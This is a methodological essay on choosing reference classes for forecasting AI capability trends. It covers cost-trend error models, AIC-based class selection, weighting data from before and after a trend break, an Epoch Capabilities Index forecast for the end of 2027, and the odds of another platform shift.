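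Christensen's better-known work, *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), follows the same industry through several changes in drive size. The first 8-inch drives held 10 to 40 megabytes when makers of mainframe computers wanted at least 300. These drives sold to makers of smaller computers instead, and improved until they could take the mainframe market too. Meanwhile, the amount of data that drives stored per square inch grew by about 35% a year for decades. A forecaster could have ignored the changes in drive size when predicting this density, but not when predicting which companies would survive.

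### How wrong an ordinary extrapolation should be

Trends also wander without any change of platform, and a forecaster needs to know by how much before calling a surprise a break. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, estimated this from the costs of 53 technologies. In their basic model, the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, changes each year by an average amount μ (mu) plus a random shock n:

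y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Each year starts from the last year's cost, so the shocks accumulate instead of cancelling around a fixed line. Let K be the standard deviation of the shocks. If a forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes and looks τ (tau) years ahead, the variance of the error is

K²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks. The second comes from error in estimating the growth rate, and it becomes larger than the first once the forecast horizon is longer than the period the data cover.

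In the real data, a good year tended to follow a good year, which made errors larger than this. Farmer and Lafond added a parameter θ for the link between successive shocks, and the variance became

K²/(1 + θ²) × [−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)]

They tested the model on 6,391 forecasts from past dates, up to 20 years ahead. With θ = 0.63, it predicted the typical size of the errors well at almost every horizon. They chose that value to match the errors, so the test is not completely independent, but one value fitted all 20 horizons.

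Solar panels provide a worked example. Their price fell by about 10% a year (μ = −0.10), with K = 0.15 and m = 33. Starting from 82 cents per watt in 2013, the formula gives these forecasts in constant prices:

| Year | Median forecast | Standard deviation of the logarithm | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 74 cents | 0.15 | 55 cents to $1.00 |
| 2018 | 50 cents | 0.47 | 20 cents to $1.25 |
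| 2023 | 30 cents | 0.73 | 7 cents to $1.26 |
| 2030 | 15 cents | 1.03 | 2 cents to $1.13 |

The 2013 price is 1.65 standard deviations above the median for 2030, so there is about a 5% chance that panels will cost more in 2030 than they did in 2013.

The same formula can give a rough range for the time horizon. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies were also noisier, with K close to 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. A seven-month doubling time is a rate of 1.19 a year, which implies K = 0.92. With seven yearly changes since 2019, an 80% range for February 2027 runs from about 10 to 160 hours, around the earlier median of 39. The record is already 12 hours and can't fall, so the bottom of the range means almost no progress. The range also includes the 130 hours implied by a 3.5-month doubling time, so a forecaster who uses the long trend with a realistic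 error band has not ruled out the fast forecast. This stretches the method, which was built for costs, and even the fastest-improving technology in the data, DNA sequencing, improved at only 0.84 a year.

Farmer and Lafond also varied how many years of past data they used. Forecast errors shrank as the history grew from 4 to 16 years, roughly as expected if the underlying rates were stable. The data contained several clear trend breaks, but they were too rare or too small for older data to worsen the forecasts on average. This favours reference classes with long histories, although about three quarters of the technologies were chemicals, most of which improved slowly and had nothing like AI's succession of new training methods.

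### The platforms that lost

Histories of technology mostly cover platforms that succeeded. They are a biased sample for judging a new proposal, because platforms that failed did not affect the performance trend and so rarely appear in studies of trends.

Japan's Fifth Generation project is the best-known omission. In 1982 the Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year programme to build parallel computers based on logic programming, in which programs consist of facts and inference rules. The ministry hoped to produce machines that could reason and converse, and the United States and Britain started large programmes partly in response. The project built working machines, but ordinary computers improved faster and the industry did not adopt its approach.

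Other promoted platforms also never became the basis of the leading AI systems. In the 1980s, several companies sold computers designed for the AI language Lisp, until cheaper general-purpose workstations could run it just as well. Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984, was meant to give machines common sense through facts that people entered by hand. In 2017, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues proposed capsule networks to overcome weaknesses of the standard image-recognition network.

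A small count shows how much the omissions matter. Suppose we generously say that AlexNet, AlphaGo and AlphaFold all beat their trends and that neural translation did not.

| Reference class | Cases | Ahead of trend | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four platforms that took over | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| The same, plus the four that did not | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| Four failures for every success | 20 | 3 | 15% |

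The last row is hypothetical because nobody has a full list of failures. The four failures named here are the ones people still remember, and counting proposals that never got beyond a few papers would lower the rate further.

The right denominator depends on whether leading labs have adopted the method by the time of the forecast. If none has adopted a promising new architecture, the class should include the failures. Once the leading labs have built their best models on a new method, as they had with reinforcement learning by 2025, it has passed the test that the Fifth Generation failed, and the first row is the closer match. However, that row has only four cases, all famous because something dramatic happened.

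Selection also affects the cost data. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no significant improvement, including nuclear power, whose cost had risen. Their error bands are therefore based on technologies already known to have improved, and may be too narrow for one whose progress could stop.

| Class | Size | What happened to the trend | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
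| Earlier AI shifts | 4 shifts | One clear jump, one apparent change of slope, one near the long trend, one unclear | Few cases, all winners |
| Training compute, from Sevilla and colleagues | 123 systems | Growth became nearly four times as fast around 2010, with no visible jump | Measures spending, not ability |
| Language-model algorithms, from Gundlach and colleagues | 1 main shift | The transformer's advantage grew with compute | Extrapolates from very small models |
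| Technology trends, from AI Impacts | 38 trends | 12 had a clear jump of a century or more | Chosen because jumps seemed likely |
| Technologies judged by Sempere | 50 technologies | 12 had a big discontinuity | Less thorough investigation |
| Sood and Tellis's technologies | 14 technologies | Long plateaus and sudden steps | Only four markets |
| Christensen's disk drives | 1 industry | Storage density kept its pace through several changes of drive size | A single industry |
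| Cost trends, from Farmer and Lafond | 53 technologies | Errors grew predictably, and longer histories forecast better | Mostly chemicals, with non-improvers removed |
| Promoted platforms that failed | 4 remembered cases | No effect on the leading trend | No complete list exists |

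## Rules for choosing one class over another

Philosophers and statisticians have proposed several rules for choosing between competing classes. To see how the rules work on AI trends, take a forecaster who wants to project the ECI two years ahead and is considering three classes of model. (Frontier models are those that were among the most capable when they came out.)

| Class | Points a year | Gain over two years |
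|---|---|---|
| All frontier models since 2022 | about 11 | 22 |
| Reasoning models from any company | 14 | 28 |
| Anthropic's models since March 2024 | about 20 | 40 |

The top figure averages the slower and faster periods before and after the trend changed in 2024. The figure of 14 points a year comes from Epoch AI, which found only 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. The Anthropic figure combines about 15 points a year up to October 2025 with about 28 since then. It is based on the company's own version of the index, so it isn't strictly comparable with the other two.

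The lowest and highest forecasts are 18 points apart. That is about the same as the gap between o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, and Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released fourteen months later.

### The narrowest reliable class

The best-known rule comes from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who wrote in *The Theory of Probability* (1949) that we should use "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled". A narrower class has more in common with the case at hand. Reasoning models are a narrower class than all frontier models, so a forecaster who considers their figure of 14 points a year reliable should use it instead of the 11 for all frontier models.

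In *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek objected that Reichenbach left "reliable" undefined. Statistics become gradually less certain as a class shrinks, and there is no obvious point at which to stop narrowing it. On a generous count, three of the four AI platforms that took over beat their trends, but with so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for that base rate runs from 19% to 99%. Forecasters would disagree about whether to use such an uncertain rate.

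Narrowing a class also reduces the precision of a trend more than that of an average. Halving the class multiplies the standard error of an average by 1.4. If models come out at a steady pace and the forecaster keeps only the newer half, the standard error of the slope is multiplied by 2.8, because the line is fitted to half as many points over half as much time.

Hájek's other objection is that there may be no single narrowest class. Two classes can be equally narrow, or impossible to compare because neither lies inside the other, as with the Englishmen and consumptives in Madeira. The same is true of reasoning models and Anthropic's models. Most reasoning models come from other companies, and Anthropic's models since March 2024 include several released before its first reasoning model. A forecaster could use only Anthropic's reasoning models, which belong to both classes. But Anthropic's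 trend steepened eight months after the first of them came out, so the forecaster would then have to decide whether to keep the models from before that break.

According to Thorn's *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, Reichenbach thought that no conclusion was possible without statistics on the overlap between the classes, and that the only remedy was to collect them. This is sound advice for an insurer, but an AI forecaster who follows it may have to wait until the models in question have come out.

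### What Hájek's solution leaves open

Hájek distinguishes two problems that arise because each class implies a different chance of survival for John Smith. The metaphysical problem is what his chance really is, and the epistemological problem is which of those numbers a person should believe and act on.

Hájek argues that the reference class problem affects interpretations of probability besides frequentism (the view that probabilities are frequencies within classes), though many philosophers regard it as a defect of that view. For example, if a probability is the physical tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome, its value depends on which features of the set-up must stay the same when someone repeats it. Choosing those features amounts to choosing a class.

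A forecaster can't avoid the reference class problem by treating a probability as only a person's degree of belief. If any consistent set of beliefs is acceptable, the forecaster no longer has to choose a class, but has no guidance on what to believe. If beliefs must also match known frequencies, the forecaster still has to choose which class those frequencies come from.

Hájek answers the metaphysical problem by arguing that every probability is conditional on something. Smith has one chance of survival given that he is an Englishman and another given that he has consumption, and there is no further, "real" chance. Likewise, the index rises 11 points a year given one class of models and 14 given another, and both figures are correct.

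Hájek concedes that this leaves the epistemological problem unsolved. Forecasters face that problem because they must publish a number. They could try to condition on everything they know about the next model, but no past model would match it in every respect.

### Narrow classes as overfitted models

The legal scholar Edward Cheng studied the problem in court cases, where each side proposes the class that helps its case. In one of his examples, a woman develops cancer after a chemical spill and has to show that the spill doubled her risk. Her lawyers want a low background risk, so they compare her with women under fifty who have no family history of cancer. The defence compares her with smokers, because she smokes.

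Cheng (2009) argues in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem* that choosing a reference class is the same task as choosing how complex a curve to fit to data. A class that is too narrow overfits, because it is defined by so many attributes that its estimates include random noise, while one that is too broad underfits by averaging over differences that matter. Statisticians have formulas for balancing the two errors, and Cheng proposes that courts use them to compare the classes the parties put forward.

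The best known of these formulas is the Akaike information criterion (AIC). It works like the BIC but has a different penalty:

AIC = n ln(RSS/n) + 2K

Here K counts the size of the errors as well as the level and slope, so it is 3 for a straight line. Burnham and Anderson (2004), in *Multimodel Inference*, explain that AIC estimates how much information a fitted model loses in approximating reality, relative to its rivals. When n is less than about 40 times K, they recommend a corrected version:

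AICc = AIC + 2K(K + 1)/(n − K − 1)

AIC values are comparable only if they come from the same data. A forecaster therefore can't fit one line to reasoning models and another to all models, then compare the two scores. Both fits must include every model, so the comparison is between one line for all models and separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models.

Suppose three companies have each released eight frontier models, four of which are reasoning models. The table uses invented errors to compare four ways of dividing the 24 models.

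| Separate lines for | Lines | K | RSS | AIC | AICc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one shared line) | 1 | 3 | 240 | 61.3 | 62.5 |
| Reasoning and other models | 2 | 5 | 96 | 43.3 | 46.6 |
| Each company | 3 | 7 | 168 | 60.7 | 67.7 |
| Each company's reasoning and other models | 6 | 13 | 48 | 42.6 | 79.0 |

The six narrow classes fit best and have the lowest AIC by a small margin. They come last under AICc, which corrects for small samples, because each of the six lines is fitted to only four points and mostly fits noise. Dividing the AI models only by whether they had reasoning training gives the lowest AICc by 15.9. Burnham and Anderson treat a statistical model whose score is more than 10 above the lowest as having essentially no support, so in this example the forecaster should use the class of reasoning models.

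Narrower classes would become worthwhile with more data. If the average squared errors stayed the same, the six-way division would do better than the two-way one once each line had seven models. A company that releases a frontier model every three months takes a year and a half to release seven, and by then developers may have moved to another training method.

Cheng acknowledges that the method ranks the classes people propose but can't find the best possible one. This limitation matters little in court, where a jury only has to decide which side's class is better. It matters more for a forecaster working alone, who has no opponent to propose a class they overlooked.

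A platform shift causes a more serious problem because AIC estimates predictive accuracy only for new data from the same process that produced the old data (Fatollahi and Alishahi, 2022, *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection*). A good AICc for the reasoning class is therefore evidence that the next reasoning model will fall near the reasoning line, but not evidence about a model built with a method that does not exist yet.

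### Which features matter

*Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem* (Franklin, 2010) proposes using statistics to find which features are relevant to the outcome. A feature is relevant if it correlates with the outcome and adds information that other features don't supply. The right class is then everything that shares all the relevant features of the case at hand. This corrects Reichenbach's rule, under which a forecaster might keep dividing a class by features that make no difference.

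Franklin and Cheng both discuss Charles Shonubi, who was convicted of smuggling heroin through New York's Kennedy airport. To sentence him, the court had to estimate how much he had carried on seven earlier trips, and it used the average amount found on other Nigerian smugglers caught there in the same period. Shonubi also collected tolls on a bridge, but toll collectors were not a sensible reference class because nobody thought that job affected how much heroin he carried.

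Relevant features are harder to separate from the rest for AI models, because reasoning training, more computing power and better AI assistants arrived at about the same time. When data can't show which features are relevant, Franklin allows the use of prior knowledge, provided that others can challenge it, as a committee of experts or an opposing lawyer would.

In this case the prior knowledge is in dispute. If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic sped up because it scaled up reinforcement learning late, the relevant feature is large-scale reinforcement learning, and which company trained a model doesn't matter once we know how it was trained. The forecaster should then combine models from every company, including each company's models only from the date it scaled up reinforcement learning. If AI assistance caused the speedup, the quality of a lab's internal AI tools is relevant, and Anthropic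 may need a class of its own. Franklin's rule helps by turning the choice of class into a question about causes, but the forecaster still has to find out what caused the speedup.

Franklin also doubts that having few adjustable parameters makes a model predict well, especially in complicated fields such as economics. Franklin suggests cross-validation instead, which means leaving out a data point and checking how well the remaining data predict it. For a trend, that means a backtest, and Epoch AI's backtest favoured separate lines for reasoning and other models.

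Sometimes the class with all the relevant features is empty or too small to use. Franklin illustrates this with an old puzzle about Jones, a Texan philosopher. Suppose that 99% of Texans are millionaires, that 1% of philosophers are, and that we know nothing about the wealth of Texan philosophers. If the two rates were close, it would hardly matter which we used. Because they conflict, Franklin considers any combination of them unreliable and the problem unsolved. We can only argue about whether being Texan or being a philosopher has more to do with wealth.

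Thorn has since proposed a formula that combines the rates of millionaires among Texans and among philosophers. It gives Jones a 50% chance of being a millionaire, but Thorn accepts that the true share among Texan philosophers could be very different.

Cases like Jones, where there are data on two classes but not on their overlap, are unusual in ordinary forecasting but typical before a platform shift. A forecaster may know how fast Anthropic's models have improved and how trends behaved after earlier shifts, but there are no data on the overlap until Anthropic has released models on the new platform.

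### Learning from disagreement across many forecasts

An insurer forecasting the survival of thousands of people is in a better position than someone forecasting the survival of one person. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) shows that two prediction models can't disagree widely and both remain consistent with the evidence if there are enough outcomes to check them against.

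The procedure has four steps:

1. Find the cases where the two models' predictions differ by more than some tolerance.
2. Separate the cases where one model gives the higher probability from those where the other does, and take the larger group.
3. Compare each model's average prediction in that group with how often the outcome occurred. The two averages are far apart, so at least one of them must be wrong.
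4. Shift that model's predictions in the group to match the observed rate, then look for the next group on which the models disagree.

Suppose two forecasting models predict whether new AI systems will pass a set score on various benchmarks, for 1,000 pairs of system and benchmark. One takes its rates from all frontier systems and the other from reasoning models. On 200 of the pairs, mostly in mathematics and coding, the first gives an average probability of 40% and the second gives 70%. Whatever share of those 200 pass, at least one of the averages will be off by 15 percentage points or more.

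If 130 of the 200 pass, the observed rate is 65%, and the predictions of the model based on all frontier models were 25 points too low on average. Adding 25 points to its predictions for this group reduces its mean squared error there by 0.25², or 0.0625. Each such correction lowers a model's squared error, which can't fall below zero, so the corrections must eventually end. By then the two models agree on nearly all cases.

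Leaving out constant factors, the number of outcomes required is

√E × ln(1/δ) / ε^3.5

where E is the models' squared error at the start, δ (delta) is the acceptable chance that the procedure fails, and ε (epsilon) is the tolerance. In Roth and Tolbert's example, the starting error is 0.1, and they want 95% confidence that the models will end up within 5 percentage points of each other on 95% of cases. This takes about 34,000 outcomes.

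There have been far too few platform shifts to provide that many cases. Even if a forecaster started with models no better than always answering 50%, which gives E = 0.25, and accepted agreement to within 20 points on 80% of cases, the formula would still require about 420 cases. AI has had four well-known shifts and a handful of remembered failures.

Benchmark results are much more plentiful. Ho and colleagues built their index from 1,324 scores. However, Roth and Tolbert's guarantee assumes independent cases from a population that stays the same. A strong model tends to do well on many benchmarks, so those scores contain much less information than 1,324 independent results would. A new platform would also change the population.

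The procedure is still useful while the current platform lasts. A forecaster might learn that the reasoning class predicts mathematics scores better and the class of all frontier models predicts WeirdML better, and then use a different class for each. But the next platform shift is a single case, and Roth and Tolbert acknowledge that their method doesn't solve the problem for single predictions.

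### Choosing the class before seeing the forecast

These methods work only if the forecaster has not chosen the classes to suit the data. Fatollahi and Alishahi argue that AIC and BIC are reliable only when there is a reason independent of the data at hand to consider each candidate.

Their main example is a cubic curve, which has four adjustable coefficients and so gets an AIC penalty of 8. After fitting the curve, someone could declare the coefficients fixed, call the result a model with nothing to adjust, and avoid the penalty. This model then gets a better AIC score than all the simpler curves, though its predictions haven't changed. A forecaster does something similar by starting a trend at the date when it happened to turn upwards, or by finding a reason to exclude one disappointing release.

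Considering too many classes has much the same effect. If someone tries 20 irrelevant ways of dividing the models, and each has an independent 5% chance of looking significant, there is a 64% chance that at least one will.

The history of a choice matters, even though the class and the data are the same whether the forecaster had the reason before or after seeing the data. Fatollahi and Alishahi explain that we can infer from the history what the forecaster would have done with different data. A forecaster who chose reasoning models because of how developers train them would have used the same class whatever the scores had been. If the forecaster instead searched for the best-fitting class, the search would have found one in any data, so the good fit is much weaker evidence for that class.

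By this standard, reasoning models are a well-motivated class. Developers had added a training stage, and a forecaster could have known this in September 2024 without looking at a trend line. "Models since April 2024" is a weaker choice, because the only reason for the date is the bend in the trend. Anthropic's models fall in between. One reason to treat them separately is that companies differ in their methods and computing power. But many forecasters became interested in Anthropic's trend because it had sped up, and the fastest of several noisy trends is likely to look faster than it is.

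Forecasters should write down the class, and their reasons for choosing it, before calculating the forecast it gives. They can still change their minds, as Cotra did after Claude Opus 4.6, so it helps to record in advance what would justify a change. An entry might read: "The class is reasoning models from all companies, because they share a training stage that earlier models lacked. I will reconsider if a leading lab replaces that stage, or if two frontier models in a row score more than four points above the trend line." If the reasons support two classes about equally, forecasters should record both before calculating either forecast.

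## Weighting several classes by relevance and sample size

A forecaster who has recorded two classes can use both, since a weighted average of their rates is often more accurate than either rate alone. The weights matter most just after a trend break, when most of the data still come from before it.

### How much old data to keep

The economists Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann showed in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (2007) that discarding all data from before a break can make a forecast less accurate, even when the forecaster knows exactly when the break happened. Older data bias the estimate towards the old rate, but they also help to average out noise. The expected squared error of an estimate is its squared bias plus its variance, so including older data improves the estimate if it reduces the variance by more than it increases the squared bias. Old data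 help most when the break was small, the noise is large and there are few new data points.

Forecasters rarely know the date or size of a break. Pesaran and Timmermann therefore also suggested making a forecast from each of several starting dates and combining the results, so that the final forecast doesn't depend on a single date.

Old data are riskier when they set the level of a trend. The economists Michael Clements and David Hendry studied why some forecasting models keep failing long after a break. Many of these models forecast that a quantity will return to its old average or trend line. After a lasting jump, the quantity doesn't return, so the forecasts keep missing in the same direction.

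Suppose an index rises 10 points a year and a new training method adds a one-time gain of 6 points. A line fitted to the old scores will be 6 points too low for the next model and every model after that. A forecaster who starts from the latest score and adds the old rate will miss the jump only once, but any error in that score will carry over into the forecast. A compromise is to shift the line by its average miss over the last few models.

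### Deriving the weight

For the rate itself, we can calculate how much weight the old data deserve. Suppose a forecaster has n1 measurements of the rate of progress from before a break and n2 from after it, each with noise variance s². The true rate changed by D at the break. If the old average gets a weight of w and the new one gets 1 − w, the expected squared error is

w²(D² + s²/n1) + (1 − w)² × s²/n2

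The old average is off by D as well as by its own noise, while the new average has only noise. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the weight with the smallest expected error:

w = (s²/n2) / (D² + s²/n1 + s²/n2)

If s = 6 points a year, n1 = 12 and n2 = 4, then s²/n1 is 3 and s²/n2 is 9, so using only the new data gives an expected squared error of 9.

| True change in rate, D | Best weight on old average | Error with best weight | Error with all 16 pooled equally |
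|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 6.8 | 16.3 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 8.3 | 58.5 |

If D = 0, there was no break, and the best weight for the old data is their share of the sample, 12 out of 16. If D = 5, the best weight for the old data is about a quarter, which reduces the error from 9 with the new data alone to 6.8. Pooling all 16 measurements equally would instead nearly double the error from 9. In this example, ignoring a large break does much more harm than ignoring the old data.

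The weight does not have to be exact. Any weight up to twice the best one does at least as well as using only the new data, so with D = 5 the forecaster could use a weight as high as 0.49.

### Partial pooling when the change is unknown

The formula uses D, which the forecaster doesn't know but can estimate as the difference between the two averages. In this example that difference has a standard error of 3.5, so a true change of 5 could easily produce an estimate of 2 or 8.

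Partial pooling replaces D with T, the typical (root-mean-square) change in rate from one platform to the next. If we average the expected error over such changes, D² becomes T² and the rest of the formula stays the same. When platforms usually progress at similar rates, T is small and the estimate moves a long way towards the old rate. When their rates usually differ a lot, T is large and the new data get nearly all the weight.

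A handful of platform shifts is too few to estimate T well. Suppose four earlier shifts gave an estimate of 5 points a year. Even if we knew all four changes exactly and they were normally distributed around zero, the 95% confidence interval for T would run from 3 to 14, and the weight on the old average could be anywhere from 0.43 to 0.04.

Real shifts are harder to use because their histories come in different units. A forecaster could convert each to a ratio of the new pace to the old. The ratio is about 1.9 for the ECI in 2024, 3.7 for training compute when deep learning spread, and close to 1 for computing costs when transistors replaced vacuum tubes. Neither training compute nor computing cost measures AI capability, so T depends partly on the forecaster's judgment of how relevant those ratios are. The forecaster should run the calculation with a low and a high T to see whether the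 forecast changes much.

### What a forecaster could have done in December 2024

By the end of 2024, only two reasoning models, o1-mini and o1, had set records on the ECI. They came 96 days apart and differ by 6 points on the scores Epoch AI used in September 2026, which gives a rate of 23 points a year. Record-setting models have scattered around the reasoning trend by about 1.2 points, so a rate based on two of them has a standard error of about 6.5 points a year. The older rate was 8.3 points a year, with a standard error of about 1.5.

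With T = 7, the formula gives the old rate a weight of 0.45, which makes the blended rate about 16. The table starts from o1's score of 142.7 and compares forecasts for a year later, when the record was 155.1.

| Method | Points a year | Forecast for December 2025 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rate only | 8.3 | 151.0 | 4.1 too low |
| Two reasoning models only | 22.9 | 165.6 | 10.5 too high |
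| Formula with T = 7 | 16.3 | 159.0 | 3.9 too high |
| Equal weights | 15.6 | 158.3 | 3.2 too high |

This is a single case, and it is not a fair backtest because the scores and the value of T come from later data. Still, it illustrates how badly a forecaster can do by switching to a new class as soon as it has enough members to fit a trend line. Ho and colleagues extrapolated the old class's ECI trend from September 2024, a date they chose because reasoning models arrived then, and found that it would have only slightly underestimated the next year's progress.

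### Combining more than two classes

The same reasoning applies to classes other than the data before and after a break. In *Model Combination and Adjustment*, Muehlhauser (2013) recommends using several reference classes, weighting them by relevance, and then adjusting the result if the forecaster knows something the classes leave out. In his example, a visitor to San Francisco predicts which restaurant they will enjoy by combining online reviews, a friend's advice and a general liking for Asian food. Just before dinner, the visitor eats a fruit that makes sour food taste sweet for an hour. None of the three sources accounts for this, so the visitor should adjust the prediction.

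Muehlhauser also proposes saying "an" outside view instead of "the" outside view. Saying "the" suggests that there is one right reference class, and it tends to end a discussion that should be about how to weight several.

Any adjustment to the weighted forecast has to use information that wasn't already used to set the weights. A forecaster who gives reasoning models more weight because of their training, and then raises the forecast because of that same training, has counted the training twice. Knowing that a company is about to release two years of delayed research would be a better reason to adjust.

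Bayesian model averaging, the standard statistical way to set weights, assumes that exactly one of the candidate models is true. As data accumulate, it therefore puts nearly all the weight on one model, even if all of them are wrong. This is a problem when weighting a straight line against a line with one bend, because neither is likely to be exactly right for AI progress. A comment under Muehlhauser's post describes a 2011 study by Monteith and colleagues, who instead weighted combinations of models and got better predictions in their tests.

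### When equal weights are better

Economists have repeatedly found that equally weighted combinations of forecasts are about as accurate as combinations using weights estimated from past performance, and often more accurate. James Stock and Mark Watson called this the forecast combination puzzle.

The usual explanation is that estimated weights contain errors of their own. Suppose two classes give unbiased forecasts with independent errors of variance 9 and 16. The best weights are 0.64 and 0.36, for a combined variance of 5.8. Equal weights give 6.3, which is hardly worse, while reversing the best weights by mistake gives 7.7. With normal errors and only five past forecasts from each class, the worse class will look like the better one 27% of the time.

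Equal weights are therefore a sensible default when there are few past forecasts to compare and no strong reason to think one class more relevant. They worked well enough in the example from December 2024, when the new rate was very uncertain. They would be a poor choice for the same two classes now, because two more years of data have made the new rate about as precise as the old one, and the two rates are far apart.

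### Overlapping classes and late weights

Forecasters often treat classes as independent even when they contain many of the same models. If forecasts from three classes each have a standard error of 6 and their errors are independent, their average has a standard error of 3.5. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.8, the average has a standard error of 5.6, so the second and third forecasts add almost nothing.

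Epoch AI's estimate of the pace since April 2024 and its later estimate for reasoning models are both 14 to 15 points a year. But eight of the 13 models used in the later estimate were also used in the earlier one, so the agreement is much weaker confirmation than two separate sets of models would provide.

Overlap between classes also changes the weights. In the example with 12 old and four new measurements, suppose a forecaster puts half the weight on the average of all 16 and half on the average of the new four. The old data then get only 0.375 of the total weight, because the new measurements appear in both classes. The formula for w assumes that the two classes have no members in common, so the forecaster should separate the old measurements from the new before using it.

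The other common mistake is to choose weights after seeing the forecasts they produce. A forecaster who wants a particular answer can get any rate between the old one and the new one by adjusting the weights, and can easily defend the choice because a quantity like T is vague. As with the choice of class, the forecaster should record T or the weights in advance. If a backtest later suggests different weights, the forecaster should use them in the next forecast and leave the original on record.

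### The ECI at the end of 2027

For the ECI, the published slopes supply most of what the formula needs. Epoch AI gives 90% intervals of 6 to 11 points a year before April 2024 and 13 to 18 afterwards. Each interval implies a standard error of about 1.5. If we take D to be the measured difference of 7.2 points a year, the weight on the old rate is

w = 1.5² / (7.2² + 1.5² + 1.5²) = 0.04

and the blended rate is 15.2 points a year, barely below the new rate of 15.5.

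The measured difference may be too large, because choosing the breakpoint that best fits the data tends to exaggerate the change in slope. When Ho and colleagues ran their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it still detected one 38% of the time on average. If the true change was half the measured one, the weight on the old rate rises to 0.13, but the blended rate falls only to 14.6 points a year. The exact size of the 2024 change therefore has little effect on this forecast. Epoch AI's later estimate for reasoning models, 14 points a year, uses more recent data but mostly the same models. Averaging it with 15.2 also gives 14.6, the rate used below.

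The starting level is a larger source of uncertainty. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026. Epoch's September trend line for reasoning models had predicted 168 for that week, with the upper end of the 90% prediction interval at about 174. If the extra 6 points are a lasting jump, the forecast should start from the record, as Clements and Hendry's work suggests. If they are mostly luck or measurement error, it should start from the trend line.

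Revisions to the index could explain some of the difference. Epoch AI fits all the scores together, so a new result can change the scores of old models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1 in the September data but 162 in Jaeho Lee's later analysis, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The method has changed too. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduces a version with better-justified uncertainty estimates. But a one-point shift like GPT-5.6 Sol's would explain only a sixth of the gap. The forecast below gives the two starting points equal weight because there is no good way to divide the rest between luck and a lasting jump.

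The range should also allow for different rates. The slow case is a return to the pace before April 2024. Anthropic is the best available guide to the fast case. nostalgebraist points out that its late-2025 acceleration appears in both the ordinary ECI and the company's own version. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and by about 24 points a year from then until Claude Fable 5.2. The second figure depends heavily on the score for Fable 5.2, because Lee puts the previous version, Fable 5.1, at 164.

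| Rate | Points a year | From trend line (170 on January 1, 2027) | From record (174 in November 2026) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2024 | 8.3 | 178 | 183 | 181 |
| Blended rate | 14.6 | 185 | 191 | 188 |
| Anthropic since September 2025 | 24 | 194 | 201 | 198 |

A reasonable forecast for the highest ECI score at the end of 2027 is therefore 188, with an 80% range of 181 to 198, if no further platform shift occurs. The 80% is a judgement, since there is no long record of ECI forecasts to calibrate it. The range extends further above 188 than below it because a company has recently sustained the fast rate for about a year, and the record-setting models have shown no sign of returning to the slow rate.

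Anyone recording this forecast should also record the scale, because Epoch says it may revisit its current calibration points of 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5. A forecast written as "38 points above GPT-5, where GPT-5 is 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet" would still make sense if Epoch changed those numbers.

When Epoch AI launched the index, it gave a rough conversion of 5 points to one doubling of METR's time horizon. If that still holds, a rise from 174 to 188 would be nearly three doublings. Such a rise is harder to translate into useful work. Hong tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

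## Allowing for a platform shift that has not happened yet

The forecast of 188 for the highest ECI score at the end of 2027 holds only if no new platform arrives before then. To drop that condition, a forecaster has to estimate how likely a shift is by then and how far it would move the index.

Some forecasts don't need this allowance. METR's long trend since 2019 already includes the arrival of reasoning models, so extending it and then adding an allowance for the next shift partly counts shifts twice. The ECI forecast does need the allowance, because its rate of 14.6 points a year comes almost entirely from models released after the 2024 break.

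### Counting past shifts

The simplest model treats shifts as a Poisson process, which means that they arrive independently at a constant average rate. Nobody knows the rate, so the forecaster averages over all the rates that could have produced the record. After k shifts in T years, the chance of none in the next t years is

(T/(T + t))^k

*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) derives this formula. If shifts happen at a rate of λ (lambda) a year, the chance of none in t years is e^(−λt). Before looking at the record, the paper weights each rate in proportion to 1/λ, so a rate between one a year and one a decade is as plausible as a rate between one a decade and one a century. After k shifts in T years, the weights become proportional to λ^(k−1) × e^(−λT). Averaging e^(−λt) with these weights gives the formula.

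They chose this prior because it gives the same answer whether time is measured in months or years, unlike the traditional alternative, Laplace's rule of succession. Laplace's rule puts the chance of success on the next trial at (S + 1)/(N + 2) after S successes in N trials. If a region has had no earthquake for ten years and a decade counts as one trial, the rule gives a 33% chance of an earthquake in the next decade. If each year counts as a trial, the chance over the same decade is 48%.

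Deep learning, the transformer and reasoning training are three shifts in the 14 years since 2012. That record gives a 33% chance of at least one more shift in the next two years, because the chance of none is (14/16)³, or 67%. If the forecaster counts the same three shifts over the 70 years since the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where AI research began as a field, that chance falls to 8%.

| What counts as a shift | Years | Shifts | Chance of another within two years |
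|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning, transformer, reasoning training | 14 | 3 | 33% |
| The same, without deep learning | 14 | 2 | 23% |
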